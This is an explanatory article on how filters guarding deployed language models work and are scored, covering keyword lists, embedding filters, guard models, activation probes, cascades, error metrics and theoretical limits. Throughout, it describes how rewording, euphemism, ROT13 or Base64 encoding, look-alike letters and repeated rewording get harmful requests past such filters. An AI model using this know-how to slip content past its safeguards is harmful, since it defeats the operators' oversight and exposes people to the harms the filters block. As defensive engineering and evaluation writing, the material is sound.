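# Keyword filters and meaning-level classifiers as guards for deployed language models

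## What filters around a language model do and how they are scored

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The companies that run these models try to keep them from helping with weapons, fraud, malicious software and other harms. They train the models to refuse, and they also use filters, which are separate components that check a request or an answer and can block it. The oldest type is the keyword filter, which flags text that contains a listed word, phrase or character pattern. A meaning-level filter is supposed to give the same verdict on texts with the same meaning, however they are worded. Some use embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Others are guard models, which are language models that developers train or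 prompt to label text as safe or unsafe.

A keyword filter catches only the words on its list, and anyone can reword a request to avoid them. Tests can measure how much better meaning-level classifiers do and how much harmless text they block, but the results are easy to misread.

### Why a model trained to refuse still gets a filter

Users can get around refusal training with jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to produce what it would normally refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post by Anthropic, which makes Claude, notes that researchers described attacks of this kind more than ten years ago and that, to Anthropic's knowledge, no fully robust deep-learning model is in production yet. A filter gives the operator another chance to stop the exchange.

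A filter is also easier to change than the model it guards. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), who present *ExpGuard*, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, note that an operator can add a filter without necessarily altering the model. An operator can also correct the filter after launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, then rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it while the model was in use. The company estimated that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

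A second layer helps most when it fails on different texts from the first. Suppose refusal training lets through one harmful request in ten, and the filter also misses one in ten. One request in a hundred gets past both if the failures are independent, but one in ten does if both fail on the same requests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its filters to "decorrelate" the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes should not line up.

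Karne (2026) argues in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a filter should be judged on the harmful requests the model would answer, because catching a request the model would have refused adds nothing. Standard evaluations count every harmful text equally, so a filter can score well by catching requests the model would refuse anyway.

### Where a filter can sit

The simplest place for a filter is in front of the model, where it can block a request before the model generates anything, but it has to judge from the input alone what the answer would contain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends that filters also read the conversation history, because a user can spread a harmful aim over several turns. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model takes in, including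 files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block.

A filter that checks the finished answer can stop a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. However, chat products show text while the model is still writing, and checking the whole answer first would make the user wait until the end.

Many operators therefore check the answer as the model generates it. *PGuard* (2026) presents a filter that uses the guarded model's internal states. It can judge the request before the answer begins, and it then scores each new token (a word or part of a word), with a separate threshold for each stage. Such a filter has to judge unfinished text, and the harmful part may not have appeared yet. The filter in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) handles this by estimating how harmful the likely continuations are. Repeated checking also raises the chance of a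 false alarm. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) feeds answers to a filter one sentence at a time and stops at the first score that clears the threshold. If each sentence of a harmless twenty-sentence answer had an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk for the whole answer would be about 18%. The real figure would be lower because scores within one answer tend to be correlated, but a threshold that suits whole answers will often be too low for repeated checks.

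A filter that checks only a model's answer can miss harm that is clear only from the request. If the request tells the model to call a dangerous substance by the name of a food, the answer alone may pass for a recipe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request. It first assesses the request by itself, then checks the growing answer in batches, each time with the full conversation as context. Anthropic's earlier design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate filters for the request and the streaming answer, and relied on the request filter to block attempts to get around the answer filter.

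Operators also combine filters in cascades, where a fast filter checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more computation. A false alarm from the first filter then uses extra computing time instead of causing a refusal, so the operator can tolerate many of them. OpenAI uses a cascade on all GPT-5.6 conversations, in which a fast classifier detects sensitive topics and a second model compares the content with a list of threats. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, the company adds activation probes, small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal states as input. When a probe flags an answer, the system pauses it on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume.

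A flagged request is not always refused. On Fable 5, the default is a fallback in which a less capable model answers it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model that returns a verdict, a policy category and a confidence, so an application can block a clear case of cyber-abuse and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a larger classifier or a person. These choices change how much harm a false alarm does without changing how often false alarms happen.

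### Threshold, recall, false-positive rate and flag rate

Most meaning-level filters turn a text into a score (how they compute it differs from one kind to another), and the operator picks a threshold, the score above which the filter blocks. Take 10,000 invented requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
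| All | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. The flag rate is the share of all texts that it blocks, here 179 of 10,000, or 1.79%. The filter blocks more harmless texts than harmful ones in this example, even at a 1% false-positive rate, because only 1% of the texts are harmful.

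An operator can measure the flag rate on live traffic without knowing which requests were harmful, whereas recall and the false-positive rate both need labels. Karne, however, uses "flag rate" for the share flagged in a set of only harmful requests, where it equals recall. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, use the term "residual risk" for the probability that a harmful text passes, which is one minus recall.

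When an operator lowers the threshold, the filter still blocks everything it blocked before, and usually more, so neither recall nor the false-positive rate can fall. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a filter, since one that blocks every text has perfect recall. Suppose filter A catches 90% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 5%, and filter B catches 80% at 1%. We can't tell from these figures which filter is better, because they depend on the chosen thresholds as well as the quality of the filters. If A's threshold were raised until it also blocked 1% of harmless texts, its recall might fall to 88%, which would make A the better filter at that setting, or to 60%, which would make B better.

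Careful studies fix the false-positive rate before scoring filters. Karne set every filter to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then kept those thresholds fixed. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to a refusal rate of 0.1% on the same collection. Outside testers cannot always do this. *Poly-Guard* (2025) points out that several commercial services, including Microsoft's and Amazon's, return a verdict without a score, so testers have no threshold to adjust. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own product, adjusts that product's threshold to match each competitor's published false-positive rate. It concedes that choosing the threshold on the same test rows it then scores slightly inflates the result.

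A matched false-positive rate also holds only for the harmless texts used to measure it. A filter that blocks 1% of casual chat may block far more of a toxicologist's questions. The rate may change when the developer updates the underlying model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures how far an activation probe's false-positive rate departs from its target after such an update if the developer leaves the probe and its threshold unchanged.

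A filter's error rates can be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) examined public code for a text-similarity filter and found that it estimated error rates by interpolating between thresholds. For one simple classifier, the reported false-positive rate was 50%, but a direct count found false positives in 23 of 1,500 harmless texts, about 1.5%. Many papers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. AUROC summarises the ranking across all thresholds, so a filter with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful texts at the one strict threshold its operator uses.

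### Four ways to change a text

Tests of evasion rely on four kinds of change. The examples all start from the sentence "My grandfather died on Tuesday."

| Change | What is different | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Words or word order | "My granddad's death came on Tuesday." |
| Euphemism | A soft, indirect or coded expression replaces the plain one | "My grandfather passed away on Tuesday." |
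| Encoding | A reversible rule replaces the characters | "Zl tenaqsngure qvrq ba Ghrfqnl." |
| Translation | The language | "Mein Großvater ist am Dienstag gestorben." |

A keyword filter that lists only "died" would miss all four. The encoded version uses ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet.

There is no sharp boundary between paraphrase and euphemism. Karne treats the difference as a scale, and writes each request in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version with the same aim. Private codes, in which an ordinary word stands for something else by agreement, are the extreme form of euphemism. A filter needs the earlier conversation to recover the meaning of a sentence written in such a code.

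All such tests assume that the rewrite keeps the original's meaning. If it has lost the harmful part, a filter is right to let it pass. To check that meaning was preserved, Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a language model to discard paraphrases that changed it, and Karne used two model judges and two human annotators.

### What a meaning-level filter has to do

A guard model should give a text the same label when only the wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos write this condition as label(G(aᵢ)) = label(G(a₀)), where G is the guard model, a₀ is the original text, and aᵢ is any paraphrase that preserves its meaning. A violation is a label flip. In their example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" both decline to help, so if a guard model labels one safe and the other unsafe, the difference comes from the phrasing.

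A filter that calls every text safe meets this condition perfectly, because its verdict never changes, and Pinneri and Louizos warn that training a guard model for consistency can push it in that direction. So the verdict must also change when the meaning goes from harmless to harmful, even if the words stay the same or nearly the same. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" use the same words to report different events. In an example from Anthropic that is closer to a filter's work, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Sometimes only the context differs. Choi and colleagues use the word "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in the value assigned to an asset to allow for risk. In that context, a request for ways to hide large haircuts is about misleading investors, but a filter that recognizes only the barber's sense has no basis for flagging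 it.

The paraphrase gap is the fall in a filter's recall when harmful texts are reworded without a change of meaning. It measures the most harmful kind of failure on the first condition. If a filter catches 80 of 100 harmful requests as first written and 50 after rewording, at the same threshold, the gap is 30 percentage points. Because the gap is a net figure, it can hide instability. In this example, the filter might have missed 35 requests it used to catch and caught 5 it used to miss, for a total of 40 label flips.

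### What each kind of evidence can show

Theoretical work can prove that, under stated assumptions, no filter of a given type meets some standard, but it does not measure how often real traffic satisfies those assumptions.

Controlled experiments can isolate what causes a guard to change its verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, studied guard models that approve or block the actions of AI agents. They translated only the user's instruction and kept every other byte of the record identical, so that a changed verdict could not come from a change in the action. They also tested English rewordings, to separate the effect of language from that of wording, and a placebo that changed only spaces, to measure how often verdicts change when only the spacing does. A limitation of such experiments is that the experimenter supplies the texts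 and may not write as an attacker would.

Comparative tests run many filters on the same texts to see which does better, though the results can depend on where each filter's threshold is set. Because the texts are fixed in advance, these tests don't measure how well a filter stops a determined attacker who adapts after each refusal.

In red-teaming, an operator pays or invites people to try to defeat a safeguard, adapting their attacks as they go. A successful attack proves that the safeguard has a hole, but there may still be one if nobody finds it in the time allowed. The results also depend on the test conditions. In its 2025 public trial, Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout and gave participants an automatic grader that immediately showed whether an answer was detailed enough to count. A real attacker would have to try out the model's instructions to see whether they worked,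 and the operator could update its filters in the meantime.

Data from deployed systems covers more real users than any laboratory study can, and it is the best source on how often filters interrupt ordinary work. It is a poor source on recall, because harmful requests that slip through unnoticed are not counted. Much of it also comes from the operators, who choose what to publish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for instance, warns that extra safety checks will sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, but does not give a rate.

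## Four kinds of filter, from word lists to trained classifiers

Every filter computes something from a text and blocks or allows the text based on the result. Keyword filters search for specific strings, embedding filters measure how close the text is to known examples, guard models estimate the probability of a verdict, and activation probes compute a score from the internal states of the model they guard.

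A small example makes them easier to compare. Suppose a shop's chatbot may discuss the price and stock of medicines but must not give doses, and three customers write to it:

- "What dose of ibuprofen should I take?" (a direct request)
- "How many of these painkillers is it safe to swallow at once?" (a paraphrase)
- "Which lamp gives a houseplant a good dose of light?" (an innocent question)

The filter should block the first two messages and pass the third. All scores below for these messages are invented for illustration.

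### Word lists and word weights

A keyword filter blocks any text that contains an entry from a list. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes a typical commercial version, which blocks exact matches in requests and answers. Its list can hold 10,000 entries of up to three words each. Many filters also accept regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many different strings. The shop could use one that matches any number followed by "mg", to catch an answer that contains a dose even if the customer never used the word "dose".

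The operator also has to decide what counts as a match. Stream, which sells chat and moderation software, matches whole words, ignores capital letters and adjacent punctuation, and can detect plurals and spellings that replace letters with digits. A filter that matched parts of words would catch "overdose" with the entry "dose", but the entry "mg" would also match "omg".

Before matching, a filter can normalise the text, which means converting different ways of writing the same thing into one form. Computers store the Latin "a" and the identical-looking Cyrillic letter as different characters, so a word with one swapped letter no longer matches its entry. The problem is common enough to have an official standard, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, sets out a typical sequence:

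1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table.
2. Turn typographic quotation marks, dashes and fractions into plain ones.
3. Separate accents from their letters and remove them.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Collapse repeated spaces.

The first step needs its own table because the standard Unicode conversions treat look-alike letters from different alphabets as unrelated. The cleaning takes negligible time and can work very well. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), another paper on AI-written text, similar cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents that had invisible characters inserted.

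Some filters also decode text before classifying it. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) searches each message for Base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, and decodes it. The published test looks for four consecutive characters that Base64 allows. Ordinary words such as "dose" pass this test too, so a working decoder must also check that the decoded text is readable.

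Normalisation repairs characters but doesn't change the wording. With "dose" and "dosage" on its list, the shop's filter blocks the direct request, but it also blocks the question about the lamp and misses the paraphrase. Adding "painkillers" would catch the paraphrase but would also block everyone who asks what painkillers cost.

A statistical relative of the word list replaces its yes-or-no entries with weights learned from labelled examples. The usual first step is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which gives each term a value. In its basic form, the value of term i is

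xᵢ = (number of times the term occurs in the text) × log(N / nᵢ)

where N is the number of training texts and nᵢ is how many of them contain the term. If "dose" occurs in 100 of 10,000 training texts, each use counts for log(100), about 4.6. A word that occurs in all of them counts for log(1), which is zero. Logistic regression then multiplies each value by a learned weight, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the sum to an estimated probability of harm:

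z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The filter blocks the text if p reaches the threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses TF-IDF to detect prompt injections, which are texts written to override a developer's instructions. The paper uses a vocabulary of up to 20,000 one-word and two-word terms and treats the method as a baseline for how much can be detected from wording alone.

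In the shop example, suppose b is −2 and the products of weight and value are +3 for "dose", +2.5 for "ibuprofen", +1.5 for "painkillers", −3 for "lamp", −1.5 for "houseplant" and zero for everything else. The direct request then has z = 3.5 and p = 0.97. The lamp question has z = −3.5 and p = 0.03, so the learned weights remove the false alarm. The paraphrase, with z = −0.5 and p = 0.38, still passes at a threshold of 0.5. The filter would also block a customer's request for a birthday card with "a good dose of humour" (p = 0.73), unless training had included enough similar phrases for the two-word term "good dose" to acquire its own negative weight.

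Word order beyond such short phrases does not affect the score. A version with only one-word terms gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same score.

### Embedding filters

An embedding filter first passes the text through a small language model that turns it into a list of numbers, or vector. The model in *Reflex-Guard* has 33 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It generates one vector for each token, and the filter averages these into a single vector of 384 numbers, then divides that by its length so that every text's vector has length 1. Two texts can then be compared by their cosine similarity:

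sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For vectors of length 1, the formula reduces to u · v.

The simplest filter of this kind compares a new text with the average of some examples. The operator collects n forbidden texts with embeddings e₁ to eₙ and calculates their mean:

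c = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

The filter blocks a new text with embedding q if sim(q, c) is at or above the threshold. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi reverse this rule in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* to keep a chatbot about Japanese export controls on topic. They average the embeddings of 86 questions that the chatbot should answer and refuse anything whose similarity to that average is too low. For a service with a narrow purpose, this can be easier than collecting examples of everything it should refuse.

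A mean represents its examples poorly if they fall into separate groups. Two embeddings at right angles each have a similarity of only 0.71 to their mean, so an exact copy of a known forbidden text could fall below a threshold of 0.75. A nearest-neighbour filter avoids this by using only the k examples closest to the new text. If their distances from it are d₁ to dₖ, the score is

d = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

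and the filter blocks the text if d is small enough. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) uses this formula, although its vectors hold a model's probabilities for the first token of its answer instead of an embedding. All its reference examples are harmful, because harmful requests formed a tight cluster while harmless ones varied widely. Distance and cosine similarity rank examples identically when all vectors have length 1, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 sim(u, v).

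The operator can also train a linear classifier on the embedding. This is the same logistic regression as before, with the numbers of the embedding e in place of the word values:

z = w · e + b

A trained classifier needs harmless examples as well as harmful ones, but it can learn to distinguish between texts on the same topic, such as questions about the dose of ibuprofen and about its price. *Reflex-Guard* offers logistic regression, nearest neighbours and five other classifiers, and by default blocks a text when its estimated probability of being harmful reaches 0.25.

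Suppose the shop averages a few dozen example questions about doses and sets its threshold at 0.75. The direct request might have a similarity of 0.91 to the mean, the paraphrase 0.82 and the lamp question 0.30, so the filter handles all three correctly. A harder message is "I don't need a dose of ibuprofen, just the price". It might score 0.88, higher than the paraphrase, because its topic and most of its words match the examples.

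For example, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from certain patients and a version that began with "administer". Frias argues that cosine similarity mostly tracks how much the wording has changed. The audit used only ten pairs of texts in each condition, and its results depended on the embedding model. Once Frias matched the pairs for shared wording, the two strongest models distinguished reversals from paraphrases fairly well (AUROC 0.79 to 0.90).

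### Guard models

A guard model processes the whole text in context, in much the same way as a chatbot does, and then estimates a label. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) writes the task as p(y | x), the probability of label y given text x. The label is "safe" or "unsafe", and the text may be a request, an answer or both together. The developer places the text in a template that ends where the verdict should begin. Like any language model, the guard then gives every possible next token a probability, and the filter needs only two of them:

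s = log P(unsafe) − log P(safe)

This difference is called the log-odds. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, use it to score Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.90 and "safe" 0.09, s is log(10), or about 2.3. An operator who accepts whichever of the two words is more likely is in effect using a threshold of zero, but can set a stricter or looser one by using s directly.

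*Shieldstral* (2026), a guard model with 3 billion parameters, answers questions instead. Its input consists of an instruction about how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the text. If a and b are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", the result is

exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

with a default threshold of 0.5. This equals 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))), so it is the log-odds again, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

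Guard models differ most in how they get their rules. Many never receive the policy itself and have to infer it from what labelled examples have in common, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out. The gpt-oss-safeguard model, released in October 2025, takes a written policy along with the text and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. With it, the shop would need only a sentence or two of policy and no training examples. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers also start from written rules, but Anthropic uses them to generate training examples.

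Some models combine both approaches. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model, is trained on its own list of harms, but *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes how an operator can replace that list in the prompt. Shieldstral's developers trained it to answer the specific question it receives. They paired the same harmful text with two questions, one about the harm it contained and one about a similar but different harm. The correct answer was "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A model that had learned only a general notion of "unsafe" would answer "yes" to both.

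Other recent guard models serve narrower needs. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), Qwen3Guard Stream, released in September 2025, labels an answer token by token during generation. Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard gives a verdict, a risk category and an explanation, according to *TRACE* (2026). *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of only 0.3 billion parameters that takes the label names as part of its input. In a single pass, it can assess the request and the answer, detect a refusal, and check for 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies.

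The shop's policy might read: "Do not state how much of a medicine to take. Questions about price, stock and delivery are allowed." A guard model that applies it well could give the direct request log-odds of +5, the paraphrase +3 and the lamp question −6. The request for "just the price" might get −2, because the policy explicitly allows questions about price. Real guard models are less reliable than this example. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites earlier work in which guard models misclassified harmless texts that contained words typical of attacks.

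### Activation probes

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers called activations. The model needs these to generate its answer, so a filter can reuse them at almost no cost. A linear probe applies logistic regression once more, this time to the activations aₜ at token t:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

The vector aₜ can come from one layer or from several joined end to end. Cunningham and colleagues use every layer, because performance fell when they used fewer.

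The score of a single token is noisy, and one stray high value could stop a harmless answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores of the last 16 tokens:

Aₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +10. Alone, the high score would correspond to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −1.25, or about 22%. A harmful passage that scores high on token after token still pushes the average up quickly. When the probe is in use, a running average does the same job:

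Aₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) Aₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the newest token counts. This version is convenient because the system stores only one number between tokens.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared ways of combining token scores on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. During generation, a probe with a rolling window caught 91% of harmful answers and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while a probe that used only the latest token caught 62% and flagged 14.5%.

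Training a probe to work during generation is also difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score each token. A harmful answer and a harmless one can open with the same harmless sentence. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that opening, since half of the examples that contain it are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each token in proportion to exp(Aₜ). Tokens with low scores then have almost no effect, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to block the rest of the answer.

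The token's position also affects what a probe measures. Mishra and colleagues trained probes at two positions in 15 models. Activations at the end of the user's request were largely independent of whether the model went on to refuse, while those just before the reply tracked whether it would refuse. A probe at the later position detected more harmful requests, but Mishra and colleagues warn that a score that mainly reflects refusal cannot catch a request the model has no tendency to refuse.

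In the shop, a probe on the request might score +3 for the direct question, +0.5 for the paraphrase and −4 for the lamp. With a threshold of 1, the paraphrase gets through at first. When the chatbot starts writing how many tablets to take, the running average might rise above 1, which would stop the answer partway.

### Cost, speed, inspection and updating

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the cost of a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the result to a total, which makes 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations, or about 377,000 per token. A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, some 21,000 times as many. The exact number of layers hardly matters, since a model with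 twice as many would still leave a gap of more than 10,000 times. Applying the same arithmetic to other filters gives these rough figures:

| Component | Operations |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier applied to a finished 384-number embedding | 768 per text |
| Probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model | 377 thousand per token |
| Embedding model with 33 million parameters | 66 million per token |
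| Guard model with 0.3 billion parameters | 600 million per token |
| Guard model with 4 billion parameters | 8 billion per token |

The figure for the probe covers only the extra work, because the guarded model has to run anyway. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which a business that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

Response times depend on hardware, so they are comparable only within one study. *Reflex-Guard* reports 37.6 milliseconds for its embedding filter and 255 for Llama Guard 2. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports an average of 0.32 milliseconds for a compiled linear classifier and 49 for Prompt Guard 2, a guard model with 22 million parameters. Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard responded up to 17 times faster than guard models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

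Delay also grows with the number of checks. Shieldstral answers one question at a time, so *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* had to run it ten times per post to cover ten kinds of harm. Models that write out their reasoning take longer still. OpenAI says that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. Agents may need a check at each of many steps, so the delay adds up. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, shortens the delay by using the guard model's activations before the model has written a verdict, in effect putting a probe on the guard.

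This extra computation does improve accuracy somewhat. Guan and colleagues found that specialised text classifiers were the most accurate overall when they judged complete answers, but probes came fairly close with much less computation.

Word lists are the easiest to inspect. Microsoft's service, for example, returns the list entry that caused a match. An operator can also rank the weights of a TF-IDF classifier to find the words that raise the score most, and a nearest-neighbour filter can display the examples closest to a blocked text. The weights of a probe or of a linear classifier on embeddings are much harder to interpret, because they apply to unlabelled numbers rather than words. A reasoning guard model explains its decisions in plain language, but OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning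 can contain invented material, including wording that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. An operator may therefore get the wrong reason for a block.

Lists are also quick to change. Microsoft says an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. Updating an embedding filter that uses a mean or nearest neighbours requires only new examples, and updating a guard model that follows a written policy requires only a new policy text. OpenAI says easy revision is a main reason to use written policies, but that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

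Retraining a classifier takes longer, and the old threshold may no longer suit the new version. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. Developers must also at least recheck a probe whenever the guarded model changes.

### How a cascade combines them

Since a probe costs so little and a guard model is more accurate, it makes sense to run the probe on everything and the guard model only where the probe finds something suspicious. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of all traffic, the average cost is

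c₁ + f × c₂

The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built began with a language model that used about a third as much compute per input as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounted for more than three quarters of that. They later replaced the first stage with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the average to about 0.055, consistent with the roughly eightfold saving they report.

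Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it does not block anything. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 harmless messages, and the second stage wrongly flags 10 of those. The system then refuses only 10 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 10% for the first stage alone. If the system blocks only what both stages flag, it can never block more harmless messages than the second stage would alone.

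The second stage can't catch harmful messages that the first stage misses, because it never receives them. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful messages and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Operators therefore set the first stage's threshold low. For their first cascade, Cunningham and colleagues chose a threshold at which the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming.

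A filter that would perform poorly alone can therefore still make a good first stage. In the test from *The Mirror Design Pattern*, which used 248 prompt injections and 276 harmless texts, the linear classifier missed 10 injections and flagged 31 harmless texts. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 14 harmless texts but missed 138 injections. The linear classifier's 11% false-positive rate would be too high if every flag meant a refusal, but a second stage could clear most of those texts. It could not catch the 138 injections that Prompt Guard 2 missed, because it would check only flagged texts.

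The first stage can detect sensitive topics instead of harm. OpenAI's cascade works this way, so its first stage would send a student's question about cell division to the second stage because the question is about biology.

The second stage can also make use of the first stage's score. In the final system of Cunningham and colleagues, the score for an exchange that the probe has passed on is

0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score)

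Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In a trial on live traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or about one in every 110 that the probe sent to the classifier.

Some combinations of filters work differently. Microsoft's service has a setting that ends the analysis as soon as a text matches the word list, without running the classifier. If the application blocks on that match, the list's false alarms become refusals. The shop could avoid this by sending matches to a guard model, which would allow the question about the lamp. The paraphrase would still get through, because it contains no listed word and would never reach the guard model. To catch it, the shop needs a first stage that can recognise a paraphrase, such as an embedding filter or a probe with a low threshold.

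## Theoretical arguments about what a filter can and cannot catch

The shop's operator can fix each miss as it turns up by adding a word to the keyword list or retraining a classifier. Several theoretical arguments conclude that such fixes can never produce a perfect filter. Each argument depends on its own assumptions, which many real filters only partly meet.

### How many wordings a list has to cover

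If a sentence has eight content words (the nouns, verbs and adjectives that carry its meaning) and a writer can choose among five options for each, the writer can produce 5⁸ = 390,625 versions without changing the word order. The AWS list has room for only 10,000 short entries, so it could not hold them all.

But a keyword filter blocks any sentence that contains a listed word, so five entries that cover all the options for one of the eight positions catch all 390,625 versions. If every position has at least one unlisted option, a writer can combine those options into a version that passes.

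Suppose the list has 32 entries, covering four of the five options in each of eight positions. Only one version of the request passes, so the filter catches more than 99.999% of versions picked at random, but someone who keeps rewording the request can still get through by finding that version.

A keyword list can work when every wording of the harmful meaning must contain a particular word that harmless texts rarely contain. Leaked passwords, home addresses and compounds with a single technical name come closest to meeting this condition. Ordinary actions have no such word. The shop's second customer asked about a dose without using "dose" or "ibuprofen", and could have replaced "these painkillers" with "them" if an earlier message had mentioned the painkillers. Answers can vary less in wording than questions, because an answer that states a dose must include a quantity, but a pattern that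 looks for "mg" would still miss "two tablets".

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple program can enforce a ban on listed phrases without error, in as many steps as the text has characters. The program can also use a little context, for example by blocking a word unless a certain other word follows it. The operator usually wants to ban a meaning, but the ban applies to strings of characters.

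### What undecidability rules out

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no algorithm can filter perfectly by meaning. Language models read and write programs, and they assume that the operator wants to judge a program by what it does when it runs. Under Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

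A program could carry out a long calculation and then, if the calculation finishes, delete all the user's files. The program is harmful only if the calculation finishes. Determining whether an arbitrary calculation will finish is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so no filter can judge all such programs correctly.

Amer and colleagues generalise the result. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. Without such an algorithm, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

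*The Two Boundaries* (2026) concludes that no content filter can determine in general whether an output violates a constraint on meaning. Rice's theorem supports a narrower claim, because it applies to the behaviour of programs and not to ordinary text such as a customer's question about painkillers. Amer and colleagues extend the result to texts that cause harm through a reader, but only for a hypothetical reader who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this is not a theorem about persuasion. The result leaves open whether an algorithm could judge ordinary prose correctly.

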